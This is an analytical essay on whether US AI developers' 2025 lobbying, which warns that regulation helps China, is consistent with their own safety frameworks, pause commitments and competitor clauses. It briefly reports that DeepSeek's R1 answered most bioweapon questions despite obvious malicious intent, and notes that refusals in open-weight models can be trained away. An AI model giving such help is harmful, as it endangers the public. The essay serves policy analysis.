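# AI developers' China-race lobbying and their own safety frameworks: are the two consistent?

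## What are the lobbying submissions and the safety frameworks?

In March 2025, American AI developers sent the White House written advice on federal AI policy. Some of them argued that rules on AI companies would help China catch up with the United States. By then, most of the leading developers had also published safety policies, and in many of these they promised to hold back models that became too dangerous to release or keep building. Both sets of documents bear on when an American developer should slow down, and it is not obvious that they are consistent.

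A submission is a company's response to the White House's request for public comments. The race argument is that the United States should avoid a restraint on its AI developers because the restraint would help China catch up or win. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it requires before it continues developing a model or releases it.

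### The request for comments

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, which he had already revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

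The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked for outside advice. The official notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), appeared on 6 February. Anyone could reply by 15 March, in at most 15 pages. Suggested topics included chips, energy, export controls, intellectual property and "risks, regulation and governance".

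The request's stated aims were American dominance in AI and making sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and it blamed Biden's order for imposing such requirements. A company that wanted something from this White House therefore had a reason to present it as a matter of American leadership, whatever its staff privately thought. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, opened the company's submission with the sentence about dominance from Trump's order. This doesn't show that the companies were insincere, but it makes the wording of a submission fairly weak evidence of what the company believes.

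The final count of replies is 10,068, according to NITRD, the federal technology programme that collected them. This excludes duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The law firm Mintz reported an earlier count in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), and in April the White House (2025) announced that it had published more than 10,000. A handful of the replies came from the developers, and several companies posted theirs in March without waiting for the government to publish them.

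The AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", came out on 23 July 2025 and proposed more than 90 federal actions, as the National Law Review reported. It is a statement of policy and does not bind federal agencies, but the three executive orders Trump issued alongside it do, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out.

### Preemption and the state bills

One thing that some developers wanted was outside the White House's power to grant. Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two routes:

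- Express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law.
- Implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement from a federal law's structure and purpose. They may find that federal rules already fill the whole field (nuclear safety is an example), that nobody could obey both laws at once, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

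On either route, courts mainly ask what Congress intended. As of early 2025, Congress had passed no general statute on the safety of advanced AI, so a court would have had very little evidence of that intent.

A president cannot preempt state AI laws alone. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that the order Trump signed in December 2025 to discourage such laws did not preempt any state law and could not have done so. Trump could instead direct officials to sue states, look for federal grants they might withhold, and draft a proposal for Congress. Federal regulations can also sometimes override state law, but Bullock doubts that existing ones override many of the state AI laws in dispute. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to Lehane's submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Asking the White House for preemption in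 March 2025 therefore meant, in practice, asking it to back legislation.

If Congress preempts state AI laws, it could replace them with a strict national standard, a lax one, or almost nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the debate, supporters of preemption usually argue that national businesses need uniform rules and that federal agencies have more expertise. Opponents reply that states can try out different policies and that voters can more easily hold state governments to account. None of these arguments depends on China. The race argument adds the claim that state rules weaken the United States against a rival whose companies do not have to follow them. Somebody could think that claim is wrong and still favour a single national rulebook for AI.

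The issue was pressing because state legislators were introducing so many AI-related bills. Lehane counted 781 by early March 2025. Other commenters cited a tracker kept by the consulting firm MultiState, which listed nearly 800, according to IAPP. These figures overstate what a developer of large models faced, since they count proposals, not laws, on any matter related to AI.

Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed the bill that worried the developers most directly, California's Senate Bill 1047. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes its purpose as preventing "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, partly by making developers liable. It would also have set up a state Board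 of Frontier Models for oversight. OpenAI was among its opponents. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, noted that the bill would in effect have become a national standard because Congress had not acted.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, while large ones would face stringent standards even for basic functions. He did not object to state regulation itself. He agreed with the bill's author that the public could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. A second attempt was therefore likely enough to worry about. Six months after the veto, OpenAI still cited SB 1047 as its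 example of the state rules it wanted protection from.

Newsom summarised SB 1047 as requiring developers to put "certain safeguards and policies in place to prevent catastrophic harm". Several developers had already promised to do something close to this voluntarily. The bill would have added a regulator and legal liability.

### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic's policy as of March 2025 shows how they work.

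1. **A capability threshold.** One of Anthropic's thresholds, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use such weapons.
2. **A test.** METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the method. Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.
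3. **A required safeguard.** For a model over the threshold, Anthropic requires a package of protections that it calls ASL-3. The package includes automatic filters on what the model will help with, limits on who has access, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model.
4. **A promise not to go on without it.** Anthropic committed itself to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this commitment, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

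Only the fourth step, a pause, conflicts with the race argument, because a company that pauses could lose its position. Testing costs money and safeguards take time, but a company can work on both while it keeps building.

Promising to stop developing a model is a much bigger commitment than promising not to release it. Under OpenAI's framework of the time, the company could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. A company that only delays a release can keep training the model and using it internally, so it loses revenue and users but not necessarily its technical lead.

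Twelve developers had published a framework by March 2025. The table follows METR's reading of which ones included a condition for stopping.

| Developer | Framework | Condition for halting release | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes |
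| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | No |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Yes | No |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | No | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | No | No |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No | No |
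| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | No |

So a company could have a framework and still not have promised to stop anything. But by December 2025, METR had credited xAI with a condition for halting release and Nvidia with one for halting development, in an updated edition of the same survey.

Many of these documents exist because of the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Four more joined later. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Several frameworks therefore date from February 2025, the month the White House asked for comments.

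One of the original signatories was Zhipu, a Chinese developer, so the promise was never purely Western. In late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed no published framework from Zhipu or two other Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI. It also showed none from Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France or the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. A missing framework does not reveal how a company treats a dangerous model, but it leaves American developers without a published framework from these three Chinese companies to point to.

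The published commitments are not very firm either. In spring 2025 no American law required a framework (some laws have since), and each developer wrote its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results. It could also revise its framework, and all twelve developers said how or when they might. Some included a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safeguards because of what other developers do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found that a company that adopted every best practice already used by any of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. It also found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. That vagueness makes the commitments easier to reconcile with any lobbying position.

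### The apparent conflict

A developer tells the government that restraining American AI companies helps China, while also publishing a promise to restrain itself. If a delay caused by a state law helps China, the same delay caused by the company's own policy would seem to as well.

Not everyone who brought up China made the race argument. The law and policy journal Just Security found concern about Chinese progress in nearly every submission it reviewed, but the requests were quite different. OpenAI and Google supported preemption, and OpenAI tied it directly to China. Anthropic, concerned about China, asked for tighter controls on chip exports and wanted the government to keep testing models for national security risks.

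When a company makes the race argument, its claim can be understood in at least three ways. On the *law-only reading*, the argument counts against binding rules but not against rules a company sets for itself. On the *any-restraint reading*, the argument, if sound, counts against every restraint that slows an American developer, including self-imposed ones. On the *tactical reading*, companies use the argument because it persuades the government, and it does not guide their own decisions.

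## What did developers ask for in March 2025, and what did they say about China?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic discussed China very differently in their March 2025 submissions. OpenAI cited China to argue against state AI laws and limits on training data, and Meta cited it to argue against restrictions on models that anyone can download. Anthropic cited it as a reason for the government to do more, while Google hardly mentioned it.

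All four had published a safety framework by then. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't name theirs anywhere in their submissions.

### OpenAI

Lehane listed four advantages that China already has over the United States. Two come from China's own system, which lets the state gather data, energy, talent and money quickly and press countries that need infrastructure funding to adopt Chinese AI. The other two, which Lehane called "regulatory arbitrage" and "copyright arbitrage", come from democracies' own laws.

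The argument about regulation goes roughly like this:

1. American states are passing AI laws that cover the whole industry, some of them modelled on the European Union's.
2. States can enforce these laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones.
3. American companies therefore carry compliance costs that their Chinese competitors escape, and may end up with less or worse training data.
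4. America's lead is small and shrinking, so it can't afford these costs. Lehane's evidence was R1, a free model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January.

The second step seems right. A state attorney general can enforce a law against a company in San Francisco much more easily than against one in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. The third step is weaker. Lehane wrote that state laws "could" impose burdens and "may" reduce the quality of data, but gave no estimate of the cost and no example of a state law that had slowed down a model. SB 1047, the only state measure Lehane named, had never become law, and the 781 state bills in the submission were only proposals. Lehane described R1 itself without exaggeration, as "at best on par with several US models".

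As a remedy, OpenAI proposed that AI companies work with the Department of Commerce on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. Officials would learn about new capabilities and risks, and could test models on secure federal premises. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier (the most capable) models. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane described the same deal, in which companies would voluntarily let the institute review their models and the government could shield them from state rules.

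OpenAI was offering little that was new. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden, and that OpenAI had been loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two earlier. Under the new proposal, states would lose the power to set binding rules on frontier model security for any company that joined a voluntary federal programme. A company that declined would presumably not get this protection, which gives it some reason to cooperate. But Lehane did not propose that a bad test result should stop a release.

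OpenAI was much less cautious about copyright. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and the company wanted the government to defend the view that training AI on copyrighted work qualifies. Lehane argued that Chinese developers will use such data whatever the law says, so if American companies lose access to it, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter column from that month, called it absurd to suggest that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for licences. The objection seems fair, since Lehane did not discuss licensing as an alternative.

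OpenAI objected to a state safety bill and to a possible copyright ruling on the same grounds, that Chinese competitors would not have to comply. Copyright has nothing to do with dangerous models, so the copyright passage is evidence that the company used the race argument against more than safety rules.

The submission contains little about OpenAI's own safety practice. The word "safety" appears three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a list of suggestions for American diplomacy on standards and foreign regulation. One of Lehane's principles for "democratic AI" is more relevant. Developers and users should be free to decide what they do with "our tools", and in return they should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" for safety and face consequences if they break them. The phrase "our tools" suggests that Lehane mainly meant these obligations for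 people who build on OpenAI's models, rather than for OpenAI itself. Lehane also did not explain who would hold anyone accountable, and three pages later asked for liability protection.

### Google

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) contains the same main request. Google asked the administration to back "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It gave two reasons, neither of which depends on China: fragmented state rules would slow AI development, and rules for frontier models should be federal because they concern national security.

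Google mentioned China in only one passage, on patents. It said that foreign entities, including Chinese ones, hold a growing share of AI patents in the United States, and that China's overall US patent grants had risen by more than 30% in a year. Google worried that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American companies, and wanted to keep a procedure for challenging such patents. Elsewhere it wrote of a "global AI competition" and warned that America's lead "is not assured".

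Google made a weaker version of the race argument than OpenAI did. It claimed that state laws would slow America down but did not say who would benefit. Google was otherwise willing to discuss geopolitics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a scholarly critique of the industry's appeals to national security, connects Google's statement that "democracies should lead" in AI with its decision to drop a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons.

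Google was also more open to federal regulation than OpenAI. As Meyer noted, it could accept federal rules on specific uses of AI, so long as developers were not responsible for misuse. It did not want rules on the models themselves. In a passage on foreign regulation, Google wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". A capability threshold in a safety framework is a checkpoint of this kind that a company imposes on itself.

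Google argued that whoever controls a given step in building or using an AI system should be liable for that step. It said the original developer often can't see how customers use its model, so developers should provide documentation rather than "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer gave the extreme example that Google would not want to be held responsible if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

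Yet safety frameworks are meant to prevent this kind of misuse. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can take precautions against misuse and still oppose being held liable for the misuse it fails to prevent. But it does mean Google wanted to decide for itself how careful to be, without a court reviewing that decision afterwards.

Google wrote in more detail than OpenAI about managing dangerous capabilities. It asked the government to keep the ability to test frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, where officials know things that companies don't. It also suggested that the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, develop voluntary evaluations and "guidelines for responsible scaling". Responsible scaling is the idea behind Anthropic's safety framework, so Google in effect invited the government to write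 guidance for safety frameworks like its own.

Google wanted countries to agree on risk thresholds. Under its proposal for "home government" testing, an American developer would work with the US government on a narrow set of national security tests, and other countries would accept the results without running their own. This would spare developers repeated testing abroad and give the US government a real role in checking models, though Google did not propose letting it block them.

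### Meta

Meta's main concern was that the government might restrict open models. A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can download, run and modify it. Meta distributed its Llama models this way. Meta gave its submission to Platformer, which quoted the central claim that open models are "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China".

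Meta argued that if the United States put export controls on American open models, developers elsewhere would turn to free Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's. It said Chinese companies would then set the standard, and the world's software would carry "authoritarian values". This is one of the clearest uses of the race argument in these submissions, because Meta named the restraint, the rival and how the rival would gain.

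Meta had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Just Security found similar arguments in the submissions of three research and advocacy groups: the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All three thought the United States had to keep leading open-model development, and feared that developing countries would otherwise adopt models with Chinese values built in.

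The weak point in Meta's argument is that open models are available in China too. Platformer noted that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention. Releasing a strong open model may help America win users around the world while also giving Chinese developers something to copy. Meta's argument holds only if the gain in users outweighs the help to Chinese developers, and the passages Platformer quoted do not address that help.

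Meta asked the government to leave decisions about releasing its open models to the company. Those decisions matter for Meta's safety framework, which includes a condition for halting release. Nobody can recall weights after other people have downloaded them, so the release decision is an open-model developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. According to Platformer, the word "safety" does not appear in Meta's submission.

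According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a business-news roundup of the submissions, Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and hold back innovation, and asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use.

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) was just as worried about China and wanted the government to do more. It expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It asked the government to prepare in three main ways.

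Anthropic's first request was for government testing of powerful models. It had asked DeepSeek's R1 questions about making biological weapons, and reported that the model answered most of them, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a national security threat, but it worried about a later model that was more capable, just as compliant, and available for anyone to download. It therefore wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, "foreign or domestic". It asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, to have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and to provide the staff and classified computing facilities to run them.

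Anthropic wrote that if evidence shows that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. In March 2025 it was not asking for that requirement, only for the capacity to find out whether it was necessary. OpenAI's and Google's submissions contain no similar statement.

It also wanted tighter export controls on chips:

- The rules should cover Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It is worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training, but very good at generating text, which modern training methods also require.
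- Countries at high risk of chip smuggling should have to sign an agreement with the US government before they can host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.
- Buyers in most countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, because smugglers could split a large purchase into small orders.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, should get more money.

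The third request was for better security at AI companies. Anthropic reasoned that anyone who steals a frontier model gets what the restricted chips were used to produce, so a single theft could seriously undermine export controls. It proposed intelligence sharing, faster security clearances and new security standards for the data centres that train and run AI.

Anthropic mostly used the race to argue for slowing China down, while OpenAI and Meta used it to argue against slowing America down. These positions are compatible in principle, and OpenAI also supported strict chip controls on China. But Anthropic and Meta disagreed about model weights. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" to keep them from adversaries, while Meta argued that export controls on open models would let China win the race. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so the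 restriction would have affected it much less than Meta.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose submission Just Security also reviewed, thought America's export controls on chips hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress".

Anthropic came close to the race argument in one place. It wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and asked the government to speed up permits for power lines and data centres. Otherwise, it warned, American developers might move abroad or postpone research, and foreign competitors could end up with the infrastructure. This is an argument for lifting a restraint because the restraint would help rivals. But the restraint is the permitting of buildings and power lines, not the regulation of models, and Anthropic's examples of countries courting American developers were in the Middle East.

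Anthropic did not ask for preemption of state AI laws in its ten-page submission. It did not defend those laws either, so the omission doesn't show that it supported them.

Anthropic gave the fullest account of its own testing. It told the White House that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It found this through internal tests and voluntary exercises with the American and British AI institutes. It also asked the government to encourage companies to disclose how they test and secure their models, and to move towards a common standard. It did not mention its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, although that was the most direct evidence it could have offered of how seriously it took the risks. Platformer thought Anthropic was deliberately presenting its worries about AI as national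 security issues because this administration would listen to those. If so, a developer can use China tactically to ask for more oversight as well as less.

### Microsoft and Amazon

The other two large developers said less about regulation. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported, from a summary of Microsoft's submission, that the company supported NIST and wanted faster permits, a stronger electric grid, access to data and protection against AI fraud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed China in a separate blog post. According to Meyer, Smith wanted more countries to have easy access to American chips, and more enforcement to stop Chinese companies from renting those chips through small data centres in Asia and the Middle East.

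Amazon asked for energy, worker training, government use of AI and international standards, according to PYMNTS's summary. Neither company's summary includes a request for preemption, which was common elsewhere in the industry. Axios found that IBM wanted it, and that the lobbying group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed.

| Developer | State AI laws | Use of China | Own safety practice |
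|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for preemption | State laws and copyright limits help China | Offered voluntary testing with the government |
| Google | Asked for preemption | Named only in a passage on patents | Mentioned its watermarking tool; proposed voluntary standards |
| Meta | Warned against fragmented rules | Restricting open models helps China | "Safety" does not appear |
| Anthropic | No request | Reason for government testing, chip controls and lab security | Reported its tests of Claude for biological risks |
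| Microsoft | None in the summaries | Reason to enforce chip controls (in a separate post) | None in the summaries |
| Amazon | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |

### What the companies said together

All six companies in the table also belonged to two joint bodies that sent very different letters to the same office on 14 March.

The *FMF Response* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the developers support to work out common safety practices, neither requests preemption nor mentions China. The forum wrote that society must manage the national security and public safety risks of AI to get its benefits. It described the science of AI safety as "still nascent", with many open questions about how to test advanced models and reduce their risks. It asked the government to fund research on measurement and risk management, work with foreign institutes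 such as Britain's, and keep offering voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after a model's release.

The forum described research on threats, evaluations and safeguards, which is the closest the developers came to telling the White House about the work behind their safety frameworks. It did not mention that all six of its members had published a framework or that they had promised to withhold models in some circumstances. If the science of testing is as immature as the forum thought, the tests that trigger those promises are immature too.

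The other letter came from AI Progress, a coalition that mainly defends the use of copyrighted work for training. Cohere and Midjourney were members alongside the six. AI Progress (2025) asked policymakers to resist "undue regulatory burdens on AI developers" in federal and state legislation, and called this "all the more critical" because of fierce global competition. It warned that unnecessary regulation would hand leadership in AI to other countries. It cited China as one example of a country considering copyright rules friendlier to developers. AI Progress also opposed any law forcing companies to disclose their training data, since foreign competitors might not have to do the same.

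Anthropic did not argue against state or federal AI rules in its own submission, but it belonged to a coalition that did. This makes the contrast between Anthropic and the other developers less clear than their individual submissions suggest. The coalition's letter is limited evidence of Anthropic's own position, though, because coalition letters are compromises, this one is overwhelmingly about copyright, and anyone would oppose burdens that are "undue".

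The two letters also make it harder to argue that the companies simply hid their safety work from this administration. The companies described that work to the White House through a body set up for that purpose, and made most of their commercial requests elsewhere. Their own submissions, read alone, give a different impression.

For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the think tank IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions that seemed most likely to contain substantive policy ideas. It found that frontier developers as a group concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and "evidence of risks". That last category includes standard risk tests and support for the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic is a clear exception here, since it put both near the top of its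 list.

### Did DeepSeek change what the companies wanted?

Platformer argued that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek became well known. If that is right, it supports the view that developers use the race argument as a lobbying tactic.

Meta had already argued in 2024 that restricting open models would undermine American interests and let other countries take the lead, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It was responding to a request for comments from another federal agency, the NTIA. In November of that year, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, made the case again in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, writing of a "global race for AI leadership". By March 2025, Meta could point to a specific Chinese company, but its conclusion had not changed.

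The company had also cited competition from China in an earlier dispute unrelated to large language models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing described American tech companies as a "key asset" for the country and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

OpenAI was fairly open about its proposals not being new. Lehane wrote that they came from the *Economic Blueprint* OpenAI had published in January, except for the copyright proposal, which updated it. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047 the previous summer, months before DeepSeek released R1.

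The companies wanted these policies before R1, so DeepSeek did not cause the requests, but it could still have strengthened the case for them. R1 was evidence of how close Chinese developers were to American ones, and someone who already disliked state AI laws could reasonably have come to dislike them more. Anthropic also used R1 to support a position it already held, in its case for regulation. It cited its own earlier essay in favour of targeted regulation, then used R1 to argue for the government testing that such regulation would need.

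In their submissions, each company used China to argue for policies that suited its business. Meta, which gives its models away, argued that the danger lay in restricting open models. Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power around the world, wanted changes to the Biden-era rule on chip exports, and Google complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Anthropic, which sells neither chips nor open models, wanted tighter controls on both. The exception is Anthropic's support for mandatory testing if the evidence warrants it, since the testing would apply to Anthropic itself.

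### What the AI Action Plan adopted

The final 28-page plan was published in July. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *The White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), contrasted it with Biden's more cautious approach, saying that the new plan treats AI development as a national imperative comparable to the Space Race and recommends removing state and federal restrictions that could slow progress.

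The administration supported OpenAI and Google's goal of limiting state AI laws but did not preempt those laws. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, one of its two main ways to limit what it saw as excessive state regulation was to direct federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. This discourages states from regulating, but a state willing to lose the money can still pass a law. Georgetown Law noted that relief from state regulation had been one of the main points in OpenAI's March proposal. It described the deregulatory stance of the administration's plan as the plan's biggest gift to the industry, but added that the specifics were "few and far between".

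Meta had mainly asked the administration not to restrict open-source and open-weight models, but the administration went further and decided to encourage them. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, called the announcement "incredibly important" the next day, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Amazon also welcomed the plan and singled out energy and infrastructure for data centres.

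The requests for government testing also had some success. The law firm Paul Hastings lists "building an AI evaluations ecosystem" among the plan's key initiatives. IAPP compared the plan with the public comments and found that the administration had told federal agencies to work with industry and NIST. This is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum and Google wanted, and part of what Anthropic wanted. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the plan to create substantive new obligations for AI developers, particularly those with government contracts.

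It is hard to know how much the submissions influenced any of this, because the administration mostly agreed with the developers about China. Trump had ordered officials in January to remove barriers to AI, before asking for comments, and Platformer predicted in March that the companies would get much of what they asked for because the administration already wanted it.

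## What did their own frameworks say about competitors in 2025?

OpenAI revised its safety framework on 15 April 2025, 33 days after telling the White House that state AI laws would help China. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the first version to describe when OpenAI might lower its safeguards because of another developer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also took less careful rivals into account in their frameworks.

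These passages mostly cover a situation in which a rival has already created the danger that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. A company that applied the race argument to itself would instead want the freedom to loosen its safeguards whenever a rival was catching up.

Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks dated from early February, so they were in force when the companies wrote to the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI were still using older versions of their frameworks, and both companies replaced them within five weeks of their submissions.

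### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has two thresholds. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one with Critical capability opens a route with no real precedent.

| Capability | High | Critical |
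|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
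| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before a model was released and protection from theft while it was being developed. For self-improvement, it required only the protection from theft. At the Critical level, the instruction in all three categories was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done in April 2025. Those safeguards also had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

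The halt is the part of the framework that conflicts most directly with the race argument. If OpenAI reached Critical first, it would have to stop while its rivals continued, and it made no exception for losing the lead. But the promise did not yet constrain OpenAI, which wrote that it had no Critical models and that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

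OpenAI's staff and executives apply all of this themselves. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do, and the chief executive, or someone they pick, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

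OpenAI's competitor clause is section 4.3 of the framework, headed "Marginal risk". It works like this:

1. **A rival acts.** Another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. **OpenAI checks.** It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
3. **OpenAI may adjust.** It can lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, under three conditions. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change. And it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

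A rival can therefore trigger the clause by developing a dangerous system, even without releasing it. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only systems that a rival has released.

The first condition depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. A model's *absolute risk* is the total risk it poses, whatever other developers do. Its *marginal risk* is what it adds to the risk from other developers' models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poorly protected OpenAI model would lead to ten attacks if no other model could help the attackers. If an equally capable rival model is already available, nine of those attacks might have happened anyway. The OpenAI model's absolute risk is then still ten attacks, but its marginal risk is one.

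This is a sensible way for one company to work out the effect of its own decision, but it works less well when several companies use it. If five developers each add one attack, each can truthfully call its contribution small, even though together they have added five. OpenAI did not say how large an increase would be "meaningful", or whether it would count the effect of other developers following its example.

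Rivals also matter in section 4.2, which covers the ordinary decision about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The advisory group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The three conditions in section 4.3 do not apply here, so OpenAI could in principle judge somewhat weaker safeguards sufficient because a similar model is already on the market, and never announce an adjustment. It did promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

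OpenAI says it included the clause because a careless rival could raise the risk so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. This differs from the race argument, which is about losing a lead. OpenAI could accept one argument and reject the other. For example, it could keep expensive safeguards while China catches up, and drop them only once they no longer protect anybody.

### An example with a Chinese model

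Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that can help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI has an equally capable model. OpenAI has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors how people use it, and bans those who abuse it.

OpenAI would first have to confirm what the Chinese model can do. This is easier with an open model than a closed one, because OpenAI can download the weights and run its own tests of the model's biological capabilities. It could also train the model further to remove any refusals, as an attacker might.

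The safeguards probably wouldn't be comparable. Even if the Chinese company had trained its model to refuse, other people could undo that training, and nobody can monitor or ban a person who runs the model on their own computers.

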